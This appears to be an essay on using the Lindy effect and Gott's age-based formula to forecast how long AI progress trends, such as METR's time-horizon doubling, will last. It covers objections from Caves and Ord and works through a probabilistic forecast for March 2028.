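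The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose a trend has lasted s years when we look at it, and f is the share of its life that has passed. If we look at a random moment, f is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend's total length is s/f, so it lasts at least t more years if s/f is at least s + t, which means that f is at most s/(s + t). The probability of this is

s/(s + t)

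Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, so s is seven years. The trend then has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years, a 50% chance of lasting another seven, and a 41% chance of lasting another ten.

Alexander describes the rule as what happens "on average", but the formula gives the median. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the average remaining life under this formula is infinite, because a few things last an extremely long time. If the average remaining life equaled the age instead, the chance of lasting t more years would be the square of s/(s + t), and a seven-year-old trend would have a 40% chance of ending within two years. The 22% figure therefore depends on which version of the law we choose, and we can't determine the right version from the trend's age alone.

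Ord also derives the formula without assuming a random moment. Suppose a trend is equally likely to end in any year, but nobody knows how likely that is. Every year it survives makes the high rates less plausible. If all rates between 0 and some maximum K seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of lasting at least T years is

(1 - e^(-KT))/(KT)

Once KT is large, this is close to 1/(KT), so the chance that a trend of age s lasts another t years is again s/(s + t). An older trend is more likely to last because it was probably one of the sturdier ones from the start, not because it became sturdier with age.

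This derivation holds only if the yearly rate can be arbitrarily close to zero and does not rise too quickly with age. Ord shows that the effect disappears if the rate grows exponentially, as human death rates do in later life. Growth that uses up a fixed resource may be closer to that case than to the Berlin Wall, because each doubling of the total uses as much of the resource as all the earlier doublings combined.

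Gott tested his formula on 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper appeared, and on 313 world leaders then in power. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that all 40 shows that had closed did so within his 95% limits, and that the limits also held for about 94.5% of the leaders. But the limits on remaining lifetime run from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that means between about two months and 273 more years, which is of little use to a planner.

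One of Gott's examples shows how much additional information helps. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the formula gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Gott then used the US Constitution and the record of earlier presidents to narrow the range to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later.

### Objections to the age argument

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects Gott's derivation altogether. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he gives the example of a stranger's 50th birthday party. Gott's formula gives the stranger an even chance of living beyond 100 and a one-in-three chance of living beyond 150.

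A second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), explains where the reasoning goes wrong. If we know only that something is in progress, it has an even chance of being in the first half of its life. Once we learn its age, that chance depends on what we know about how long such things usually last. Caves had offered Gott a bet on this in 1999, using the six dogs over ten years old among the 24 that belonged to members of his department. He offered to bet $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

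Gott answered that the formula applies to a random dog, while the oldest dogs in a group are "special by definition". Ord shows that both men have a point. If we guess at every age that a dog will live as long again as it already has, half our guesses will be too high and half too low. But the guesses will mostly be too low for puppies and too high for old dogs, so they balance overall but aren't accurate. Caves accepts the formula only where nobody can identify a typical time scale.

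AI progress does have some known time scales, such as how long it takes to build a data centre or design a chip. It is harder to say when the trend began. The table applies the formula to four possible starting points, as of May 2026.

| Starting point | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model (June 2018) | 7.9 years | 20% |
| GPT-2, the first system in METR's series (February 2019) | 7.2 years | 22% |
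| Start of METR's 89-day doubling time (January 2024) | 2.3 years | 46% |
| o1-preview, the first reasoning system in the series (September 2024) | 1.6 years | 55% |

Any starting point less than two years ago gives a chance above 50%. These figures are consistent because they describe different trends. If the doubling time of time horizons went back from three months to seven, that would end the recent trend but not the older one. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to say when the trend began and what would count as its end.

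The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people pay attention to trends when they are striking. Suppose all trends last exactly ten years, and people discuss them only after the first five. The formula gives each trend under discussion an even chance of lasting as long again, but none of them will. The formula can also predict too short a life. Gott would not use it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Charts of AI progress attract attention because growth has been fast, and it is unclear whether that happens early or late in the trend.

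Critics also object more broadly that a trend's age explains nothing and that extrapolation needs a causal explanation. For example, a company's revenue might have grown sixfold every year for three years and now be $30 billion. At that rate it would exceed world output, roughly $110 trillion, in a little over four and a half years. The formula gives the trend a 40% chance of lasting that long, although we know it can't.

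Alexander replies that the same demand applies to people who predict a plateau. If they have a model of AI progress, they should be able to say how it treats the growth of data centres and improvements in algorithms, and where existing models go wrong. If they have no model, he asks why they don't use Lindy's law as their default.

This is a persuasive answer to someone who simply declares that growth is about to stop, because a forecast of an early plateau is as specific as a forecast of continued growth and needs just as much support. But it does not show that the age formula is right, since a person without a model could also decline to give a single number. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Alexander himself writes that the best method is to understand the process behind a trend, and he offers the formula only for people who distrust all such explanations.

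### A forecast with an uncertain slowdown

A forecaster can combine continued growth and a plateau in one forecast. The following example does this for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of March 2028. It starts from 16 hours in March 2026, the minimum METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview.

For the current growth rate, the example uses METR's doubling time of 131 days for systems released since 2023. This figure gets half the weight, and the ends of METR's 95% interval, 107 and 161 days, get a quarter each. The ends get more weight than the interval alone would justify because it leaves out other sources of error, such as the choice of tasks.

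The age formula gives the chance of a slowdown in each year. In March 2026 the trend was about three years old, so the chance of it lasting another year was 3/4 and the chance of it lasting another two was 3/5. That leaves a 25% chance of a slowdown in the first year and 15% in the second. For simplicity, each slowdown happens in the middle of its year, and the doubling time stays at 131 days until then. In half of the cases growth then stops, and in the other half the doubling time returns to 196 days, the average since 2019.

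| Course of growth | Probability | Time horizon in March 2028 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in the first year | 12.5% | 42 hours | 12.5% |
| Stops in the second year | 7.5% | 290 hours | 20% |
| Slows in the first year | 12.5% | 290 hours | 32.5% |
| Continues, doubling every 161 days | 15% | 370 hours | 47.5% |
| Slows in the second year | 7.5% | 550 hours | 55% |
| Continues, doubling every 131 days | 30% | 760 hours | 85% |
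| Continues, doubling every 107 days | 15% | 1,820 hours | 100% |

The running total passes 50% at 550 hours, the median forecast. It passes 10% at 42 hours and 90% at 1,820 hours, so the 80% prediction interval runs from about one week of full-time work to about eleven months. The constant-growth benchmark, 760 hours, is well inside this range but above the median, because the example allows for a slowdown at any time and for only a modest speed-up.

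The bottom of the range depends heavily on the age of the trend. Counting from 2019 would raise the bottom from 42 to 290 hours and the median to 760, without changing the top. But horizons doubled more slowly before 2023, so counting from 2019 would give the age of a different trend. The figures also depend on the starting value. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 24 hours, every figure in the table rises by half.

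A forecaster who knows something about the causes should change the probabilities. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* includes a model that combines the age formula with a known time scale, so a long record still counts in a trend's favour, but less than under Gott's rule. For instance, firm evidence that companies could not keep increasing their spending on data centres beyond 2027 would be a reason to raise the 15% for the second year.

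The example leaves out METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, because it is based on few systems. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach about 4,700 hours. A result above 1,820 hours in March 2028 would therefore suggest that the forecast should have allowed for faster growth. A result below 42 hours would suggest that the chance of growth stopping early was underweighted.
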